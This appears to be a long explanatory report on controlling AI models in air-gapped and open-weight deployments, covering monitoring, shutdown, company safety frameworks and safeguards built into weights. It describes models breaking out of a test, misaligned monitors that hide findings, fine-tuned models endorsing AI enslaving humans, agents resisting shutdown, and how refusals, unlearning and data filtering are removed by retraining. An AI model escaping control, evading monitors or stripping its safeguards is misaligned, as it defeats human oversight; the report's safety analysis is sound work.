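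An air gap is also a limit of this kind. It removes some safeguards, because the developer cannot watch the model, but it also makes it much harder for a misaligned model to copy its weights to an outside server or contact anyone. Shah and colleagues suggest air-gapping even a company's own model and leaving only a narrow channel through which people can use it.

How dangerous a model remains after it is disconnected from outside networks depends on its job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three relevant features of a deployment: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the model has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. Disconnection reduces only the channels. A model that runs a power station from an isolated network could still black out a city. A model on a classified network could slant its summaries, and analysts would pass its conclusions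 on to people outside the network.

Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. A strict air gap would have removed the network path they must have used. But many useful systems can't work behind an air gap, because they have to act directly in the world. Operators also face commercial pressure to loosen permissions. On an isolated site, an operator can grant one extra permission after another without any outsider noticing that the original safety argument no longer applies.

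### Review without the developer

Review depends much more on which people and models are on site. Shah and colleagues propose that a cheap monitor check everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive one, which keeps costs down. Suppose an agent on an isolated site takes 20,000 actions a day and the cheap monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Clearing those 200 false alarms by hand, at five minutes each, takes almost 17 hours. If a stronger model can dismiss nine out of ten, one person can clear the remaining 20 in an hour and 40 minutes. Without the stronger model, the site needs at least two full-time reviewers or a less sensitive monitor, which will miss more of the real cases.

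The developer could supply a stronger model for local use, but the site may lack the hardware to run it, and the developer may not want the weights of its best model on someone else's machine. A second copy of the agent's own model would be easier to supply, but it may have the same fault. Shah and colleagues want control arguments to hold even if the monitors are misaligned and don't report what they find. Meeting that standard is difficult for hosted models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities ways to verify that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy.

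Human reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much, and some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review. A control argument for a long deployment also depends on reviewers staying accurate for months. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of harmful actions at first and that rate falls by five percentage points a month, they will catch 60 per cent after six months, and the share they miss will have quadrupled from 10 to 40 per cent.

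A developer with many customers can measure such a decline and retrain its staff, but a technician on an isolated site may never have seen a real case, so there is little to measure. The operator could hide known examples among the alerts, ideally ones the developer prepared before installation, and count how many the technician finds.

Control arguments also need secure weights, which at an air-gapped site depend on the operator's locks and on how well it vets its staff.

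### Stopping a model safely

On a disconnected machine, a stop button works only if someone is close enough to press it and knows when to press it. Automatic shutdown doesn't need a person, but Shah and colleagues expect it to suit only deployments where speed is critical, because a false alarm interrupts useful work. In most cases they would investigate first. If nobody at an isolated site can investigate at night, the operator has to choose between accepting more interruptions and letting a model that has raised suspicion run until morning.

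Stopping a model can be dangerous. If a model is steering a car towards a wall, shutting it off leaves the car moving, so something else has to brake. That fallback might be simpler software or a less capable model that people trust more. But a simple system may not be able to take over safely in a situation that a more capable one has created. Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars have methods for keeping a safe way out available. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear how to apply these methods to the less structured work that language models do.

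They suggest regular drills in which the fallback takes over. An operator can run these drills offline if the machine carries its fallback with it. A warehouse robot's fallback may be to lock its wheels. A surgical robot needs a surgeon who can finish the operation by hand, so a hospital whose surgeons have lost that skill can't safely stop the robot during an operation.

### Operators who want control and operators who don't

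A cooperative operator of an offline robot or a classified system can therefore still carry out most of a control plan. The developer has to contribute before installation, when it can recommend permissions, supply a monitor, train the reviewers and test the whole arrangement. After that, its specialists can help only if the operator contacts them.

Adversarial holders of open weights can discard every part of the plan, but not all of them want to. A fraudster wants to remove a model's refusals because they get in the way of fraud, but doesn't want the model to conceal its mistakes or ignore a command to stop. The fraudster therefore has some reason to keep logs and an off switch, though these would protect the fraudster and might do nothing for the victims.

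Some people want to give up control of AI systems. In April 2023, an anonymous developer used early agent software to build ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity", though it caused no serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how common these motives are. Careless operators, who grant an agent broad permissions for convenience and never read its logs, are probably more common than either group.

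### The dispute over open models

Researchers disagree about how much these uncontrolled copies matter for loss of control. The same report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this outcome implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, argues that nearly all control research assumes an operator who takes basic precautions. In August 2024, its author asked several researchers why they worried less about open models. Most answered that the danger would appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world time to react before open ones caught up.

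The essay gives four reasons to doubt this. AI companies might not disclose what they found. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a serious warning. A single company that kept publishing weights would be enough to create the risk, and governments had not committed to stopping it. A ban would have to be global and would probably require severe penalties and extreme surveillance, which the author does not advocate.

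Some of this has changed since the essay was published. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, although its concern was hacking. But there is less time to react, because open models now follow closed ones more closely. The essay relied on an estimate that they were about a year behind, while most measurements from 2026 show a lag of four to seven months.

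One researcher who works on control replied to the essay that careful developers' models could help defend against uncontrolled ones, so the world would be better off with some controlled models even if others ran without safeguards. Another commenter pointed out that publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the computing power to run it on a large scale. This limits what a small group could do, though it offers less protection against harms that need only one copy of the model.

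Tests at release may also underestimate what an open model will later be able to do. Another reply cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply fine-tune it to reason through problems at length, using 1,000 worked examples. Nobody could do this when the model was released.

Concordia AI and Z.ai, by contrast, leave loss of control out of the risks identified in their 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they still recommend suspending a release if the model crosses the limits for loss of control in a companion framework. Z.ai publishes open-weight models and so benefits from this conclusion, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*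 makes a similar distinction. It discusses open weights mainly as a misuse problem, and loss of control in connection with AI companies automating their own work.

The two positions are compatible, because there may be no plan for uncontrolled open models and also no good evidence that they have raised the risk so far. The practical disagreement is over what to do in the meantime, especially whether a developer should have to show that its model would be safe if someone ran it without controls.

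A lack of evidence means less when few people can collect it, and according to the framework, developers can't observe how people use downloaded models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people notice 80 per cent of control failures in hosted models but only 5 per cent of those in private copies. If ten failures were known in hosted models and two in private copies, the real totals would be about 12 and 40. The true count for private copies could also be zero. The breakout in OpenAI's tests also involved a company's own models, where the researchers who were questioned in 2024 expected trouble to appear first.

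Some laboratory evidence supports the essay's position. The framework cites research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. These results show that people can misalign a model by modifying it, perhaps by accident, but not that a modified model has escaped anyone's control.

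Researchers could get better evidence by testing whether the most popular modified versions of an open model resist correction or shutdown more often than the original does. If the modified versions don't, and a survey found that most people who run them keep basic controls in place, Concordia AI and Z.ai would have a much stronger case. Cloud companies could also report how often agents keep running after their owners try to stop them, with separate rates per thousand agents for open and closed models.

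The most important test is whether an open model, after fine-tuning and with good tools, can rent computing power and keep copies of itself running without human help. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent servers. There is time to prepare if the strongest open models still fail this test. If they pass, open release would make loss of control worse, because the developer could shut down a hosted model that did this but not a downloaded one.

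## Company safety frameworks and the decision to release weights

In most cases, the developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights. The largest companies describe how they make such decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks and respond to the results. Companies began publishing these voluntary documents in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of the frameworks focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act on their own.

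Company safety frameworks rely heavily on safeguards that work only while a model stays on the company's servers. A company that wants to publish the weights therefore needs a different safety argument from the one it uses for hosted products.

### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

A company first describes a harm it wants to prevent and the ability a model would need to contribute to that harm. It then tests the model for that ability and, if the model has it, applies safeguards chosen for that harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, monitoring for new jailbreaks, and security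 against theft of the weights.

Tests can't show exactly when a model reaches a threshold, so companies try to leave a margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, sets numerical thresholds for hacking ability. Meta first gives the model simple exercises, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". The test is fairly sensitive, because a model that succeeds in only 13 per cent of single attempts would reach 75 per cent over ten. Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches 75 per cent in any category as "high" risk, and won't deploy it before running harder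 tests. One of these is an attack on a company-sized network with standard defences. If the model completes even one such attack without setting off an alarm, the high rating stands.

A high risk rating used to mean "Do not release". Under the new version, it means "Deploy with mitigations", so Meta may deploy the model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The decision then depends on whether those safeguards work where people will use the model.

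### Safeguards take over from incapability

Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Between May and August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), an essay on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that each company then had to prevent both misuse through its API and theft of the weights. The companies cited classifiers or filters as protection against misuse, and security as protection against theft. In safety-case terms, the companies had moved from arguing inability to arguing control.

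According to the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their API safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. The essay also expressed doubt that most of the companies could keep criminal groups from stealing the weights.

The companies have described the same change themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta released it because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company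 could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Publishing the weights undoes both parts of this argument, so a company that relied on safeguards to justify hosting a model can't justify an open release the same way. It has to show that the model isn't dangerous without those safeguards, or that some of them survive retraining. Otherwise it has to argue that the release adds little risk, or that the benefits justify the risk.

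### What four frameworks say about weights

OpenAI's current rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the foundation of its approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it added in May 2026 to cover new legal requirements. The table compares both documents with the other three companies' frameworks.

| Company | Safeguards that need a hosted model | Provisions on open weights or on other developers' releases |
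|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers; exemptions for trusted users; quick action against customers who break the rules | Covers stolen weights, but has no clause on publishing weights or on copies that customers run |
| OpenAI | Classifiers for biological misuse; detection of and response to incidents | May lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
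| Google | Monitoring and response; learning from incidents after release | May accept weaker security for weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
| Meta | Classifiers; rate limits; identity controls; abuse monitoring; logs | Extra training before publication to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities |

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it has had little need for a rule on publishing them. Whether to let a customer run its own copy of a model would be a more practical question for the company. Under the closest provision in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships.

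If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, Google can't rely on its clause on benefits alone. It must also judge that the remaining risk of deploying the model is acceptable. In judging this, it may consider how capable other public models are and how few safeguards they have.

Meta writes the most about open weights. For a hosted model, it assumes attackers can send requests and use the best available jailbreaks. For published weights, it assumes they can also keep training the model. For its biological safeguards, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that responds safely to at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, and to at least 40 per cent when the requests come with jailbreaks.

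If the tries were independent, a model that only just met the second figure would have about a 99 per cent chance of answering a request at least once in five tries. The refusals therefore need to be backed by monitoring that detects repeated requests, which a private copy of the model lacks.

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. If version 1.2, like version 1.1, might be high-risk without safeguards, Meta could not use hosted classifiers to justify releasing the weights. Its framework would also require it to update the model's published risk assessment, because moving from closed to open release counts as a material change.

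### An audit of one framework for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes closest to testing a whole framework for hidden reliance on the developer hosting the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai reviewed all six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published in July 2026. They looked for protocols that depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and for each one they found, they proposed an approach that doesn't need that control.

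The reliance is heaviest for models of intermediate risk. For these, version 2.0 calls for customer identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All of these measures require users to access the model through the developer. The table lists the main substitutes.

| Protocol that relies on the developer | Why it fails for open weights | Substitute |
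|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Users needn't deal with the developer | Download platforms and companies that deploy the model check users |
| Filters on the API | Anyone running a copy can leave them out | Filtering the training data; safeguards trained into the weights; optional filters for willing operators |
| Oversight of deployment | No central point from which to watch | Signs of abuse on comparable hosted models; checks on publicly hosted variants; shared warnings |
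| Tests of the model as deployed | Users can modify it | Tests of deliberately modified versions; auditors with full access to the weights |
| Rollback | Existing copies keep working | A more cautious decision before release; responses by others afterwards |

Some of these substitutes, such as data filtering and tests of modified versions, work no matter who runs the model, because they are finished before the first download. Others shift control from the developer to another party, such as a download platform that can remove dangerous variants from its site. Concordia AI and Z.ai concede that indirect monitoring doesn't make up for the developer's inability to see how people use the model, and that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

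The audit doesn't measure how much risk each substitute removes, so it is better evidence of which safety measures fail than of which substitutes work. It also covers only open weights. A company that licenses a closed model to a cooperative air-gapped customer would need fewer substitutes.

### Why the threshold has to be lower

Concordia AI and Z.ai judge the risk of a release along four dimensions.

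*Deployment environment* covers where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. The developer of a hosted model can set some conditions for all users, but people may run a downloaded model in a hospital, a bank or a private project.

*Threat source* means whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including accidents and misaligned models. It covers four kinds of actor who might misuse a model deliberately. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks, while skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it, and the best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the company that built the model. A single professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

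*Enabling capability* is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Evaluators can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they must judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning.

*Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For instance, it is higher if companies that make DNA to order check those orders for dangerous sequences.

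The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb.

A model should cross that threshold at a lower level of capability if its weights are public. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to commit a crime with a model's help, and that 20 would succeed if it had no safeguards. A hosted service that stops 95 per cent of those successes reduces that number to one. With public weights, all 20 succeed. To keep the total at one, the developer could publish only a model weak enough that one person in 1,000 would succeed with its help. If twice as many people try because nobody is logging their requests, the limit falls to one in 2,000.

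Concordia AI and Z.ai don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Resilience is especially hard to judge because a developer can't confine released weights to one country. A model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals install security fixes within days but dangerous in one where they take months. Resilience may also change after a release, and it may rise partly because defenders can use the model too.

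### Green, yellow and red zones

The developer's assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or maliciously retrains the model, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or offering the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit for unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures taken by the rest of society can still limit the harm.

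The yellow zone is difficult because many of the measures that make its risks tolerable no longer apply once the weights are public. Time spent on an API doesn't make the model less dangerous, so the developer needs a better reason to move it from yellow to green, such as having removed the dangerous ability, shown that the built-in safeguards survive retraining, or found evidence that defenders are now better prepared.

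Concordia AI and Z.ai cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel, but they don't say which zone the model was in before or after the two-week delay. Because its safeguards were easy to bypass, a green-zone rating would have to mean that the model was acceptable without them.

They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and advise developers to review the threshold periodically.

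### Testing the most dangerous version of a model

A worst-case fine-tuning test shows a developer what others could turn its model into once they have the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai call such tests necessary before open release. They cite research showing that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. A developer that tests only the version with safeguards would therefore underestimate these capabilities most in its largest models.

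The best-known example is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published together with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The modified model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model's weights.

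This is close to a pure inability argument, and it relies on none of the four powers after release. But it assumes that OpenAI's High level is the right limit for a model nobody can monitor or withdraw. Concordia AI and Z.ai would ask for a lower limit.

Thinking Machines tested two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. Versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk. Thinking Machines describes these results without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the margin was.

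OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss by training it for a harmful purpose, whereas Thinking Machines tested what Inkling would do once it stopped refusing. An attacker could go further and teach Inkling skills it lacked. Meta's framework sets the stricter standard because it requires training the model in the dangerous field before Meta publishes weights.

A developer can also test a model only with the methods available at the time, and later methods may draw out more of its capabilities, as happened with Llama 3 405B. Thinking Machines expects to need a different safety approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

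### When similar models are already available

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. People could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous fields, and defenders already had to deal with them, so withholding Inkling would not have taken those abilities away from anyone. The argument is sound but limited, and a policy that ignored it would forbid harmless releases.

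However, the comparison has to cover more than test scores. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Size also matters, because many more people can misuse a new model that runs on a home computer than an existing one that needs a server, even if the new model is no more capable.

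The developer's choice of comparison models also matters. Concordia AI and Z.ai want the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below that level. But a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring can't download a closed model, so the strongest open-weight model may give them abilities no other download offers, even if it is well below the best closed models.

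Small increases in risk can add up even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5 per cent over the best one available, and every developer considers 5 per cent acceptable. After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled, though no developer approved a doubling. Developers can also excuse their own releases by arguing that they add little to what others have already published.

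By measuring risk against a fixed baseline, a developer can see how much the whole series of releases has changed it. Anthropic uses something like this in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, where it considers what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta likewise counts a harm as new if people couldn't cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A developer still can't undo earlier releases, so it may reasonably decide that withholding its own model would achieve nothing. At that point, a single company can no longer really make the decision well.

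Companies that mostly host their models also use marginal risk. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is weak if the other developer has published its weights, since almost any safeguard on a hosted model is stronger than none.

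Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

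Anthropic doesn't allow itself the same excuse when it is clearly ahead. It promises that if it has a model that could automate AI research and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Developers of open-weight models could adopt a similar rule for any dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has.

### What people gain from open weights

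The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by Concordia AI and Z.ai, accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Many of these benefits come from users' independence from the developer, which also deprives the developer of the four powers. A clinic can keep patient data on its own premises, and a school without a reliable connection can run a model locally. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Businesses can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and they can leave a supplier that raises its prices.

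Open weights also help safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusal training is because they could examine and modify open models. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, although they can't reproduce the training without the data and code. Defenders can also build on the weights, as OpenAI did when it turned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that classify content according to a written policy.

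The political argument for releasing weights is that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in an essay reported by Fortune. Meta would gain from weakening its closed competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on Meta's motives. Concordia AI and Z.ai likewise argue that open weights let more countries and organisations take part in developing and governing AI.

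Some of these benefits don't require publishing the weights. A developer can license a copy to the clinic under a contract that requires logs and updates, and a hosted fine-tuning service can adapt a model to a neglected language. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings on the developer's servers. But the developer chooses who gets such access and can end it, so it is a poor substitute for published weights if a researcher's findings might embarrass the company or a government fears a foreign supplier will cut it off.

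## Safeguards built into the weights

A developer that publishes its weights can still influence every copy through training, which happens before anyone downloads the model. If a model never learned how to culture a dangerous virus, every copy lacks that knowledge, even one on an air-gapped server. This kind of safeguard requires none of the four powers, so nobody has to read logs, run a filter or deliver a patch. It fails only if someone changes the weights or supplies the missing knowledge.

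If operators leave the weights alone, the safeguard stays in place without further effort. If operators are adversarial, its value depends on how much retraining it takes to undo. Researchers usually measure this retraining in training steps or tokens. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text, and tokens are the word fragments that models process. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most durable.

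| Method | When the developer applies it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After the main training | The model declines dangerous requests |
| Unlearning | After the main training | The model can no longer use knowledge it has acquired |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually after the main training | Later retraining fails to bring the knowledge back |
| Filtering of training data | Before the main training | The model never reads the dangerous material |
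| Removable modules | During the main training | Dangerous knowledge collects in parts that the developer deletes before release |

### Suppressing what a model already knows

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from up to trillions of tokens of text. A shorter phase, post-training, then shapes how it answers. Refusal training is part of post-training, so it leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. On one biology test with long written answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to respond. Wallace and colleagues showed that further training could bring refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. After additional training in biology, the model outscored human experts on the same test. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to retrain one, because others have already modified thousands of open-weight text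 models to disable their safeguards, according to a count by Casper and colleagues.

Unlearning goes further and tries to suppress the knowledge itself. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to text on the forbidden subject towards random values, while keeping its response to other text steady. After unlearning, a model may do no better than chance on a test of the subject, but it can relearn the subject quickly. In an example from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with NPO, another common method, answered 26 per cent of four-option biosecurity questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. After retraining on 60 samples of the removed material, it answered 63 per cent correctly. So few samples could hardly have taught it the subject from scratch, which suggests that most of the knowledge was probably still there.

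Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this recovery, for instance by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks fail. Its developers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test such models, even the most resistant give way after several hundred training steps, and many do so within dozens. A step can cover 16 or more examples, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. Methods that resist tampering longer also tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

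*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) suggests why the inventors' results don't last. It tested published models that others had treated with well-known unlearning methods, some of them designed to resist relearning. A few methods slowed relearning under some training settings, but none prevented it once the testers tried a wide enough range of settings. An inventor who tries only a few settings can therefore report, in good faith, resistance that a more persistent attacker would overcome.

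New methods keep appearing. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, adding BECON to NPO held the model to 36 per cent after the same 60 samples. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes preparing a model to resist learning a forbidden skill later, whether or not it has that skill now. Given the field's record, a developer would be unwise to base an open release on such a method before outsiders have tried hard to break it.

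### Deep Ignorance

Filtering keeps dangerous material out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed public test of filtering for open-weight models. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien who co-wrote the incident response plan.) The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist text. The filtering targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which the team measured with WMDP-Bio, a public test designed as a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

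Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 specialist terms, which another language model extracted from scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining collection, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 examples to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and other text. Because most documents never reach the classifier, building and running the whole filter took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms.

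| Filter | Biological threats, multiple choice | Biological threats, each answer judged alone | General abilities, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version of the biology test. The filtered models scored higher than that on multiple choice, perhaps partly because the format is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so the second version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored at about chance. Filtering had little effect on general abilities. The word search alone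 lowered scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final phase recovered nearly all of that.

The team then tried to undo the filtering by retraining the models on specialist papers about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstood. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after the team fine-tuned them on harmless encyclopaedia text. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training. Even a cooperative operator, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own records, could therefore disable a post-training safeguard without meaning to or noticing, whereas the effect of filtering would probably survive.

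Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining for 10,000 steps costs about $50 in rented computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore what filtering removed. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, describes the same models as still well below the unfiltered one after that retraining, so full recovery may cost more. Either way, the computing cost would hardly stop the novice in the example safety case, who had up to $30,000. Only one person has to pay it, because they can publish the retrained copy for others to use.

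Good data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers to retrain on, and the WMDP collections and tests had cost over $200,000 to create. Assembling dangerous material would take more expertise than making a harmless stand-in, but nobody has established how good the material has to be. The team's attacks are also only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as assistants, so the results may not carry over to the strongest open models of 2026.

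The team tried to strengthen the safeguard by mixing false information about biological threats into the training data, expecting it to make the truth harder to learn. The false information brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

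### Why results differ between companies

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reported a smaller effect at Anthropic. Researchers there used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25, so filtering removed a third of its advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss in coding, prose or general knowledge. The strict *Deep Ignorance* filter removed about 42 per cent of that advantage on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's researchers did not test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

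They also found that a filter can do well in tests but fail in use. Their most accurate classifier on artificial examples was a large model working from written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter. The artificial examples were probably too unlike documents on the web.

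At OpenAI, a milder measure had no visible effect. The company had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content and roughly halved the text from several biology-related collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, although it should have lagged if the reduction had worked. A model trained on half as many papers about a subject may still learn most of the important facts, because papers repeat one another. The comparison tests the halving, so it is weaker evidence about filters that remove nearly everything on a narrow topic.

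Outsiders can't tell what made the difference. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering used. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. This secrecy weakens any claim that a published model is safe because of filtering. When a company says that it "filtered" its data, readers can't tell whether its filtering was more like that of *Deep Ignorance* or that of gpt-oss.

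### Finer filters and larger models

Research in 2026 tried to make filtering more precise and to test whether it works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a news report about a drought contains one sentence on disease, this kind of filter can delete that sentence and keep the rest. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

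The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the lost medical ability as with RMU.

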